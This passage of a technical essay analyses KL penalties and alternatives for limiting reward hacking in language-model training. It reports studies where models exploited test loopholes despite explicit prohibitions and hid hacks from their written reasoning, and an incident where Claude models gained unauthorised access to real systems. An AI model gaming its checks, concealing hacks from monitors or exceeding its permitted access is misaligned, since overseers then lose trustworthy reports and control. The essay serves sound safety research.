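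Cohen and colleagues still defend KL divergence against at least one alternative, *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. If the limit is 0.01, no event's probability can rise more than one percentage point above its probability under the reference policy.

Under a total variation limit, moving one percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the limit wherever it goes, so an optimiser will move it to whatever earns the most proxy reward, even if the reference never does that. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions that become more likely under such a limit are those that maximise the reward. If some other action had become more likely, moving a little of its probability to the best action would raise the reward without increasing the distance. The result holds even when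 the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

If the KL distance is finite, outcomes that are impossible under the reference policy stay impossible, but the limit does much less to prevent very rare ones. Cohen and colleagues mainly blame the reference policy, because it leaves too many outcomes possible.

### An imitator that asks for help

They propose changing the imitator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed one that acts only when the plausible models of the demonstrator agree. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the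 imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three equally plausible models give the following probabilities for actions X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | |
| Model 2 | 50% | 49% | 1% | |
| Model 3 | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 60% | 39.7% | 0.3% | never |
| Cautious imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

A policy that always chooses Z is 5.7 nats from the ordinary average but infinitely far from the cautious imitator, because the imitator never takes an action to which even one plausible model gives zero probability.

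If the true demonstrator is among the models that the imitator keeps, the lowest probability those models give an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. Lowering the reference probabilities can only increase a KL distance, so every policy within a given KL budget of the cautious imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. The true demonstrator stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the demonstrator's initial weight. Nobody knows that weight in advance, so the designers have to estimate it and choose α well below it.

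Such an imitator would be useless if it constantly asked for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite, so the probability must shrink towards zero. They also simulated an imitator that learned to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency. A client would leave if the recommendations clearly differed from what the human agent would have chosen. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of that agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or roughly once for every 25 client requests, and no client left.

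That example has a small, known set of models, one of which is exactly right. For language models, nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator or a good approximation, so Cohen and colleagues have no experimental evidence that it would make a KL penalty safer. An obvious substitute is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because models trained in similar ways could all miss the same possibility.

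The proposal also limits what the agent can do. If no policy is close to the cautious imitator, the agent has to keep stopping to ask. And if one plausible model of human Go players gave move 37 zero probability, no policy with a finite KL distance could play it. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and expect the method to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but not the best a superhuman system could do.

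### Distances that compare meaning

A better imitator would not fix the line-break problem, because even an accurate model of people assigns probabilities to details that nobody cares about. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, try to fix a version of this problem by changing the distance. In their example, models describe a picture of a small cat. The reference usually answers "cat", one trained policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". If "kitten" and "table" are equally rare under the reference, both policies are equally far from it by KL distance, although only "table" is wrong.

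Na and colleagues use the *Wasserstein distance*, the lowest total cost of rearranging one distribution into another:

W(π, ρ) = minimum over rearrangements of Σ (probability moved from y to y′) × c(y, y′).

The cost c(y, y′) is the distance between two tokens in the reference model's embedding space, where tokens with related uses tend to lie close together. It is therefore small for moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" and large for moving it from "cat" to "table". Computing the exact distance at every token would be too slow, so the method uses a smoothed version restricted to likely tokens and near neighbours, which adds 2.5% to the time for each training step.

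GPT-4 preferred a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the Wasserstein penalty to one trained with KL in 60.8% of comparisons on Reddit summaries and 61.6% on dialogue, with each method at its best penalty strength. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure for summaries fell to 53.2%. On programming problems, another 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% in one attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.3% with KL. These gains are useful, but none of the tests measured reward hacking.

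Na and colleagues also measured how well each penalty tracked changes in meaning. They compared responses from the trained and reference policies using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. A smaller KL penalty correlated with greater similarity at 0.17 for summaries and 0.02 for dialogue. For the Wasserstein penalty, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.17. Two responses from the same policy can also differ a good deal, which would keep all four correlations low. Even so, the dialogue result is the most direct evidence that KL distance can be almost unrelated to how much the content of a response has changed.

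In practice, the new penalty and the KL penalty mostly rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.917 during training on summaries. Like the KL penalty, the new one compares possible next tokens, and a plan can be surprising even when its words and their order are ordinary. The measured distance between two words may also be small when the difference between them matters most. For example, "increase" and "decrease" appear in much the same contexts, so a policy that swapped one for the other in medical advice might receive only a small penalty.

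A Wasserstein distance can also lose the protection that Cohen and colleagues value in KL, because it stays finite when the policy does something impossible under the reference. If every two different actions were a distance of 1 apart, it would equal total variation distance. Unequal distances between actions change which ones an optimiser favours, but the policy can still move a small amount of probability to a terrible action while the Wasserstein distance stays small. To prevent that, the distances between actions would have to reflect how bad the terrible action is, and embeddings do not contain a reliable measure of harm.

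## Choosing the strength when hacking cannot be detected

A tuning plot works because someone can tell when quality starts to fall. Farquhar and colleagues' complaint about the penalty's strength applies when nobody can. In the earlier three-response example, A is an ordinary answer, B is a better one, and C is rare under the reference but gets a score of 8. Suppose 8 is the overseer's considered opinion of C. In what I'll call the good world, the overseer is right and C is a brilliant answer, while in the bad world C is worth −5 and the overseer can't tell.

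### The same evidence in two worlds

| Policy | Share of C | Average score the overseer sees | True average in the bad world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| Optimum at β = 8 | 0.2% | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 3.0% | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 48% | 4.51 | −1.79 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 99.9% | 7.99 | −4.99 |

In the good world, the scores equal the true averages, so the developer should choose the smallest β available. In the bad world, any β below about 4.6 makes the model worse than the reference, and even the best β, about 8, raises the true average only from 1.093 to 1.096.

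Training produces the same responses, scores and KL distances in both worlds. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely in both leaves the odds between them unchanged, so more runs at more strengths would not help. The average score more than triples from β = 2 to β = 1, but this jump could come from reward hacking or from the policy discovering a brilliant answer. It is a good reason to read the responses, which helps only if the reader can judge them.

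The choice of β then depends on how likely the developer considered the bad world before training. If the probability is 50%, C is worth 1.5 on average, and the lowest β gives the highest expected true reward. If it is 60%, C is worth only 0.2 on average, and the best β is about 2.3. No measurement from the training run can show which probability is right.

*Wrong the Same Way* gives a real example of runs that earned nearly the same reward but behaved differently. The researchers trained a small transformer to multiply single digits, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and also one particular wrong answer, the same for every problem. Several learning rates brought the checker's average reward to within 0.001 of the best. The share of wrong answers among accepted ones rose on average by 3 percentage points at the lowest of these rates and by 60 at a rate three times as high. The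 researchers varied the learning rate, not β, but a developer who saw only the reward would have had no reason to prefer one run to the other.

If someone discovered that C is worth −5, correcting its score would be better than changing β. Training with the correct score at β = 0.5 gives a true average of 1.45, compared with 1.10 for the best β under the wrong score. A well-chosen β is therefore most useful against hacks that nobody has identified, but nobody can use those hacks to choose β.

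### Auditing a sample

In a middle case, a better judge exists but is too slow or expensive to score every response in training. A specialist might spend a day on an answer that the ordinary overseer scores in three minutes. At β = 2, C makes up 3% of the policy's responses, so a specialist who always recognises C has a 95% chance of finding at least one among 100 responses. If the specialist recognises only one C in five, a 95% chance requires about 500 responses.

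Finding C in the reference's output would take about 3,000 responses. Auditing a policy after some training takes far fewer, because the hack has become more common by then. The KL calculation can also help auditors choose which responses to read. At β = 2, C is 30 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, while B is only 1.5 times as likely, so sorting responses by this ratio puts C at the top. In real text, harmless habits such as a preferred line spacing would also rank near the top.

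All this assumes that the specialist doesn't share the overseer's mistake. If both would score C at 8, a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. More time probably helps with errors caused by haste, as in the reading task of Wen and colleagues, but may not help with a strategy that no available expert understands.

### Tasks with planted loopholes

Developers can also deliberately leave a flaw in a training task that they know how to catch a model exploiting. They then train at several values of β and count how often each policy exploits it. *SimHack* (2026) describes two such setups, built from medium and hard programming problems. A program earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either a thorough set of tests or a weaker check. In one version, the model can overwrite the function that runs the weaker check. In the other, the prompt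 asks for minimal code, and the weaker check runs only the examples in the problem statement. The researchers use the thorough tests to separate honest solutions from hacks. They also sample the reference policy up to 1,024 times per problem before reinforcement learning starts to measure how often it already hacks.

A β that limits a planted hack may not limit an unknown one. Suppose the planted hack has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference and scores one point more than honest work. By the formula for the best policy, a β of 0.43 holds it to 1% of responses. At the same β, an equally rare unknown hack would make up 9% of responses if it scored two points more than honest work, and 51% if it scored three points more.

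With pass-or-fail rewards, every hack scores the same amount above a failure, so this problem disappears. But a sweep over β is then less informative, because β doesn't change the ratio of hacks to honest passes in the optimal policy.

The most informative sweep so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming problems whose tests had three working exploits, such as exiting early with a success code. The prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them. At penalty strengths of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, every model learned to hack in most runs. In a further sweep up to 0.1 on a 32-billion-parameter model, lower strengths led to hacking sooner and more consistently.

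The penalty had some effect, but at the usual strengths it did not reliably prevent a hack that the prompt explicitly forbade. The experiment's setup limits what this result shows. Describing the exploits in the prompt probably made them more likely under the reference model than an undiscovered hack would be. The researchers had also removed the easy problems, so for the smaller models a hack may have been nearly the only way to pass. They also used the penalty from GRPO, whose effect against a response levels off as the response becomes common. A stronger penalty, or one with the correct gradient, might have worked better.

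Golechha and colleagues also compared runs with β = 0 and β = 0.02 for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. With the penalty, the models more often hacked without mentioning the hack in their written reasoning, which matters for detection. For the smaller model, this happened even though the hacking rates were similar. The researchers don't claim this as a general effect, because they had only these two comparisons and no repeat runs.

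It could happen, though, because the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the final program, while the reward for passing depends only on the program. If the reference discusses cheating in 1 of 100 reasoning texts, a policy that always discusses it adds 4.6 nats to its KL divergence without increasing its reward. The policy can avoid that increase by reasoning as the reference would and still submitting the exploit. If this explanation is right, raising β could make hacks harder to find by reading the reasoning, even while it makes them somewhat rarer.

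KL penalties also had a modest effect in other tests where the reward had known flaws. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), which trained models in environments with known loopholes, reports that using KL to keep the policy near its reference changed its behaviour only marginally. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), the reward was the model's own certainty, which a model can raise without becoming more accurate. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the rise in certainty in a 7-billion-parameter model under all four measures of certainty, and moderately reduced collapse in a smaller model.

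*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept β on Reddit summaries with a gold reward available. Higher values of β kept the policy closer to the reference but limited exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves, regardless of direction.

### Strengths set before training

A developer might instead choose a KL budget by deciding how much harm to tolerate. Solving the bound on rare events for KL distance gives the largest distance that keeps an event below a chosen rate.

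| Rate under the reference | Budget to stay below 0.1% | Budget to stay below 1% | Budget to stay below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 nats | 0.014 nats | 0.37 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.006 nats | 0.082 nats | 1.1 nats |
| 1 in a billion | 0.013 nats | 0.15 nats | 1.7 nats |

This doesn't require detecting hacking during training, and it holds whatever the proxy rewards. But the budgets are far smaller than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.014 nats would let B's probability rise only from 10% to about 15%, even if C didn't exist.

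The developer also has to know the rate of hacking under the reference, and measuring it requires recognising the harm in the reference's samples. If 1,024 samples of a problem contain no hack, as they might in a setup like *SimHack*'s, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. Keeping the hack below 1% would then allow only 0.005 nats of KL divergence from the reference. It is risky to skip the measurement on the grounds that the people whom the reference imitates hardly ever do such things, because Cohen and colleagues show that a good imitator can give an action far more probability than its demonstrators would.

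Strengths computed from data depend on other assumptions. The rule from Aouad and colleagues sets the KL budget at about the logarithm of the number of usable comparisons, and it assumes that labels follow the true reward apart from random errors. In the bad world, the labels are wrong about C in the same direction every time, so training on more of them only reproduces the mistake more accurately. For 10,000 comparisons, the rule can allow up to 9.9 nats, and a policy needs only 6.9 to answer C every time.

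The rule that Laidlaw and colleagues derived from the proxy's correlation with the true reward does better, provided someone knows the correlation. In the bad world, the correlation under the reference policy is 0.36. At the strength this implies, the best policy under their χ² penalty answers B 93% of the time and C 7%, for an average true reward of 1.50, much higher than under any KL penalty. But the correlation is hard to measure. If a perfect judge scored 500 of the reference policy's responses, there is a 61% chance that none of them would be C. In that case, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, and the rule would prescribe no penalty.

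### Stopping early with a bound on the error

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for stopping training without using the true reward during training. A policy's total reward is a sum over all pairs of situation and action, where each pair's reward is multiplied by how often the pair occurs under the policy. These frequencies make up the policy's occupancy measure. Every reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of occupancy measures, and a policy earns more by moving further in that direction. The proxy and the true reward point in somewhat different directions, and the rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between them.

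Consider one step of training that moves the occupancy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further away, so in the worst case the step makes an angle of φ + θ with it. If that exceeds 90 degrees, the step could lower the true reward. The condition φ + θ > 90° is the same as cos φ < sin θ, and cos φ is the rate at which the proxy reward is rising, as a fraction of the fastest rate possible. So training should stop when

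proxy gain ÷ distance moved in occupancy < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector.

The length is measured after removing any part of the reward that no policy can affect. With θ = 30°, training stops once the proxy rises at less than half its fastest possible rate, and with θ = 60°, at less than 87% of that rate. The rule closely resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' strength rule, because a correlation r is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is the sine of the same angle. The main difference is that theirs gives more weight to situations that the reference often visits.

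The geometry also explains why true reward tends to rise before it falls. Early on, the policy can move in the proxy's direction, which also increases the true reward if the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees. Eventually some probabilities reach zero and can't fall further, so the policy has to turn and move along that boundary. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and at some point the true reward may start to fall.

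To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated many small decision problems, including gridworlds, cliffs, trees and random environments, and paired each true reward with proxies at various angles. They varied optimisation in two ways, one of which was a bonus for random behaviour. This amounts to a KL penalty with a uniformly random reference policy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation increased. In the rest, a developer could have optimised the proxy fully without losing any true reward. Falls were less severe for agents trained to be short-sighted, which fits the results for MONA.

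The stopping rule prevented the fall in every case. It also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as *any* true reward within the angle could start to fall, even though further training would still have helped for most of them. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues also derive a training objective that finds the policy with the best worst-case reward by penalising movement at right angles to the proxy in proportion to tan θ, but this objective needs the same bound.

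If the bound θ is too high, the developer loses some reward, but if it is too low, the rule may protect no better than unlimited optimisation in the worst case. For example, with an assumed angle of 30 degrees and a true one of 60, training could continue while the true reward fell at up to half its fastest possible rate. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data, or directly from expert judgements of the true reward, but a developer lacks those judgements when hacking is undetectable. In the three-response example, with the responses weighted equally, the angle is 0 degrees in the good world and 165 in the bad one. A developer who can't rule out the bad world has to assume an angle above 90 degrees, where no step is safe.

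### How well developers detect hacking now

How much this matters in practice depends on how much hacking developers miss, and the public evidence on that is indirect. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the evaluation group METR, Rein (2026) finds that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding what they do. Recent incidents, including attacks on other companies' systems, left plenty of evidence in reasoning texts and logs. Rein warns that this evidence is useful only if the AI can't tamper with the tools that record and display it.

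Finding evidence takes work even when it exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, and Anthropic discovered a fourth case among them, from January 2026, only in August while assembling material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

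Catching all four known cases is reassuring but doesn't establish much about the scan's sensitivity, because a scan that catches only half of such cases would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The first pass also looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are easy to search for. When a model writes weak tests for its own program, there is no comparable sign to search for.

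In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about and that is present across most contexts. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

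The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was relatively lightweight, relied only on the company's internal report, and concerned misalignment in general, not only reward hacking during training. Still, it describes a situation much like the two-world example, in which the developer's observations would have looked similar if the risk had been higher.

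Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks. A developer who chose β by such a benchmark would have the same difficulty.

### Patching the hacks that people can see

One could reply that all this is premature, because developers can see most current reward hacking and deal with it case by case. Farquhar and colleagues call this *patching*, and it is part of why they thought current systems did not need MONA.

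Patching can work well when the detector is good. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested several remedies on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned a planted hack from its fine-tuning examples. A penalty for each detected hack brought the hacking rate below 20% without hurting legitimate performance. Raising the penalty also reduced hacking on two programming benchmarks outside the training task, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning examples worked even better, keeping hacking close to zero throughout reinforcement learning. Both remedies let the model move freely towards honest solutions, whereas a larger β would restrict that movement.

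The number of errors a patch removes is a poor guide to its value. In the multiplication experiments of *Wrong the Same Way*, two patches that removed the same number of the checker's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. The checker's errors most worth fixing were those that accepted a mistake the model already tended to make on many problems, because training on one problem then reinforced the same mistake on others. A developer can look for these errors before training by sampling from the reference model and checking which of its common mistakes the reward accepts.

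I think the reply is right about priorities for most current training runs, because a developer who can find and correct hacks gains more from doing so than from adjusting β. The reply is weaker as evidence that few hacks go unnoticed, because the hacks people know about are the ones somebody noticed.

A developer can get a rough estimate of how many hacks go undetected by having two monitors review the same responses independently and applying the capture-recapture method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one monitor finds 30 hacks, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15 = 40. The monitors have found 35 different hacks between them, so about five are missing from both lists. The true number is probably higher, because a hack that one monitor misses is more likely to be missed by the other, and the estimate leaves out hacks that no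 monitor could recognise.

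## Keeping, dropping or replacing the penalty

Most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty, but many developers who train on checkable answers have dropped it. They dropped it mainly to speed up training, and there is no sign that the objections from Farquhar and colleagues influenced them. Other researchers instead try to limit hacking by restricting the policy in another way or by making the reward harder to exploit.

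### Reasoning models without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, starts from GRPO and removes the KL term. The paper argues that a model learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers can move far from its initial version, so the penalty isn't necessary. This argument is weak by itself, since the "pls halp" policy had also moved far from its reference.

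The recipe's choice of reward makes the argument for dropping the penalty more reasonable. The recipe avoids reward models because policies tend to hack them. Instead, it gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. A language model rewrote the training problems so that every answer is an integer, which is easy to check. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek's earlier model from the same base had scored 47% after twice as many training steps. But the paper credits five other changes with the improvement over plain GRPO and gives no separate figure for removing the penalty.

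Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty in the reward, with one in the loss, and with neither. The version without a penalty had the best average score across two mathematics benchmarks and one of science questions. Dropping the penalty also saved computation and left fewer settings to tune. The reward was 1 for an answer that matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and they left out proofs and multiple-choice questions because this rule couldn't grade them reliably.

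Some methods kept the penalty that year. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes one method that subtracts a per-token KL penalty from the reward and another that uses the k2 estimator of KL divergence.

### What a checkable reward changes

In RLHF the penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. This reason doesn't apply when the reward comes from a rule that compares two integers, because the rule is equally reliable on any text. A penalty on the whole response also grows with the response's length. If a reasoning model moves 0.05 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, the total is 500 nats, and even at β = 0.001 the penalty would subtract 0.5 from a reward that is at most 1. Some of that movement is useful. Hu and colleagues saw their model recheck its own work more noticeably at about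 the time its training reward jumped.

This argument depends on a reliable checker, and many checkers are much less reliable than a comparison of integers. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, used a language model to write tasks and the programs that check them. A second model judged that 76.4% of the tasks had checkers too weak to enforce a correct solution, and that 10.9% revealed the answer in the agent's starting files.

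The team had the second model repair the faulty tasks. Training on the unrepaired tasks raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on one benchmark from 49.4% to 59.8%, and training on the repaired set raised it to 65.6%. On a harder benchmark, the score rose from 20.5% to 27.3% with the unrepaired tasks and to 29.6% with the repaired set, but the difference between the two sets is about the size of the measurement error. The team argues that the repairs helped because stronger checkers leave the model fewer shortcuts.

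A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute for these repairs. When a shortcut and a genuine solution pass the same check, the best policy under the penalty keeps the reference model's odds between them. The team tried a small penalty. Lambert, who worked on the recipe, reports that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version has no penalty.

### What recent model reports disclose

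*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model released that December, describes a penalty whose best strength varies by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. The developers also corrected the penalty used in GRPO, whose push against a response, 1 − ρ/π, levels off as the response becomes common. They multiply k3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the responses. Differentiating this product gives an extra term, and apart from the factor π/π_old the push becomes

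(1 − ρ/π) + (ρ/π − 1 + log(π/ρ)) = log(π/ρ).

This is the correct gradient for reverse KL, so a developer who wants a KL penalty to restrain hacking should probably use this version.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes another open-weight model, whose developers removed the KL term from reasoning training to speed up improvement. For training on conversation and writing, they combined fixed rules, reward models that output a number, and language models that write evaluations. The report says the numerical reward models are easier to hack, while the written evaluations are more robust but noisier. Its account of this training doesn't mention a KL penalty.

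The final stage of GLM-5's training is in effect a KL penalty with no other reward. To recover skills that later stages have eroded, the developers use checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers and score each token by log(π_teacher/π). The average of this score is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the teacher. Some of these teachers have already been through reinforcement learning, so if one had learned a hack, this stage would help to preserve it.

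*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a penalty on the squared log-ratio between the current policy and the one that generated the latest responses. The penalty doesn't keep the model near a frozen reference. Lambert reports that Moonshot's recipes from K2 to K3 use no reference policy, and describes a wider shift in agent training toward limiting drift from the sampling policy rather than from the original model.

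The reason for the shift is numerical. An agent's run may take twenty or more turns, the policy may change before the run finishes, and the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the policy. In the terminal-agent experiments, instability grew once runs exceeded ten turns and was absent below five. Developers now often ignore tokens on which the two sets of probabilities differ too much. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when models were trained from scratch with a reward only at the end, GRPO collapsed without a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy.

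Limiting each update doesn't limit the total distance from the original model, so a policy could still learn a hack gradually. *DAPO*, for example, stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 28% since the last round of sampling. Nineteen such rises in a row would make the token more than 100 times as likely.

A policy trained without a penalty doesn't necessarily keep drifting away from the original model. Lambert shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0 in which the KL distance rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. Lambert also cites research finding that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to reach solutions close to the original model. Measuring the distance is still useful in such runs, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

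### Quantilisation and ratio limits

One alternative to limiting the KL distance is to limit how much likelier any single behaviour can become. In *Quantilizers*, Taylor (2016) proposed *quantilisation*, which ranks the reference policy's possible responses by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked responses that together have probability q, and samples from them in the same proportions as the reference would. Each kept response becomes 1/q times as likely, and all others become impossible. No behaviour can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference, even if nobody anticipated it.

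The KL distance of this policy from the reference is log(1/q). For a behaviour that the reference shows once in a million responses, the table compares the maximum rate under this policy with the maximum rate that a KL budget of log(1/q) allows.

| Fraction kept (q) | KL distance | Highest rate under quantilisation | Highest rate under the KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
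| 0.01 | 4.6 nats | 1 in 10,000 | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 nats | 1 in 1,000 | 55% |

The limits differ so much because a KL budget restricts only the average log-ratio, while quantilisation forbids any ratio above 1/q.

The same reasoning applies to harm of any kind. If harm is never negative, a quantiliser causes at most 1/q times as much on average as the reference does. It also earns the highest proxy reward possible under this limit. A policy that obeys the limit can give each response at most 1/q times its reference probability, so it does best by giving the highest-scoring responses that maximum until the probabilities add up to 1.

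In the three-response example, q = 0.1 keeps only B and C, and the policy answers B 99% of the time and C 1%. If C is really worth −5, the average true reward is 1.93, compared with 1.10 for the best KL penalty. At the same distance of 2.3 nats, the KL-penalised policy with the highest proxy reward would answer C about 43% of the time. If C is really worth 8, however, quantilisation at this q averages only 2.06 and misses nearly all of the available gain. A much smaller q would capture that gain, but it would also favour C when C is a hack, since q = 0.001 leaves only C.

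Quantilisation also blocks the extreme policies of catastrophic Goodhart. Under the power-law reward, where a score exceeds t with probability 1/t², the top 1% of responses score 20 on average. No policy with a ratio limit of 100 can average more than that, whereas a KL limit allows arbitrarily high averages.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can choose a response only if that response is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's reference probability. Best-of-100 therefore keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour at or below 1 in 10,000, as quantilisation does at q = 0.01. A reinforcement learning run that ends at the same KL distance as best-of-100 has no such guarantee, so the two can carry very different risks. A developer can approximate quantilisation by drawing 1,000 responses and picking one at random from the ten with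 the highest scores, but this takes a lot of computation for each answer.

The guarantee is only as good as the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues imagined an imitator that takes an action 1% of the time although its demonstrators never would. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 could take that action every time, because it can take any action up to 100 times as often as the reference does. This limit is the same for deleting a database and deleting its backup if the reference does both equally often, and it restricts rare good behaviour as much as rare bad behaviour. If the reference plays move 37 once in 10,000 games, the same quantiliser plays it in at most 1% of games.

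For agents, the limit has to apply to whole runs. If an agent quantilises each step separately with q = 0.01, each action can be up to 100 times more likely than under the reference. These ratios multiply, so a sequence of ten actions can be 10²⁰ times more likely. But ranking whole runs requires generating many of them, which can cause harm outside a simulation.

### Pessimistic rewards

The other approach is to change the scores themselves. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, add a stage between training the reward model and training the policy. They adjust the reward model r to minimise

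(average r of best-of-n responses chosen by r) − (average r of the reference's responses) + w × (error in predicting human choices).

The first two terms lower the scores of the responses the reward model would select. The last term counteracts this wherever the human comparisons support a high score. A response that scores well only because the data contains nothing like it should therefore lose its advantage. The weight w sets the balance between these two effects.

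Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. They used a 32-billion-parameter language model to judge how often each policy's summaries were better than the human-written ones.

| Reward model | Win rate with a KL penalty | Distance | Win rate without a penalty | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 nats | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 nats | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

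Removing the penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model, which shows why developers who use such a model tend to keep the penalty. With the pessimistic model, removing it helped, and the resulting policy did about as well as the best policy at 9.2 nats despite being 114 nats from the reference. This is good evidence that a large distance doesn't itself make a policy bad. It also supports Farquhar and colleagues' view that distance from the starting policy is a poor measure of risk, although summary quality is only a small part of what they had in mind.

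The method produced only slightly better summaries than an ordinary penalty (40.8% against 40.2%). The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, where the true reward was known. The method scored 98.3 on this task, compared with 91.8 for ordinary training with a KL penalty. Pessimism also made best-of-n sampling more reliable, raising its win rate on summaries from 32.0% to 39.2% at n = 64.

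The method worked even though the final policy was 114 nats from the reference, which is somewhat surprising because the adjustment stage searched for overrated responses with best-of-64 sampling, which stays within 3.2 nats. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for best-of-n policies that the preference data covers, assuming the reward model could represent the true reward. That guarantee doesn't extend to the final policy, and larger models might find errors that this one missed.

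Pessimism addresses scores that the data doesn't support. But if labellers consistently prefer a misleading argument, the data does support a high score for it, and the last term in the formula keeps that score high. The developer also has to choose w in place of β. This choice is also hard without a trusted score, because too much pessimism rejects good responses and too little allows hacking.

### Planning for errors in the reward

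Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a KL penalty leaves the wrong objective in place, because training still maximizes the proxy score, though within a smaller region. They propose assuming that the scores for a prompt could be wrong by a total of δ points and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*. Regret is the gap between a policy's true score and that of the best policy the developer could have chosen had they known the true scores.

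The worst case turns out to be simple. It adds all δ points to a single response i. The best policy would then always give that response and earn rᵢ + δ, while the chosen policy earns its average proxy score plus δπᵢ. The worst-case regret is therefore

the largest value, over responses i, of rᵢ + δ(1 − πᵢ) − average proxy score.

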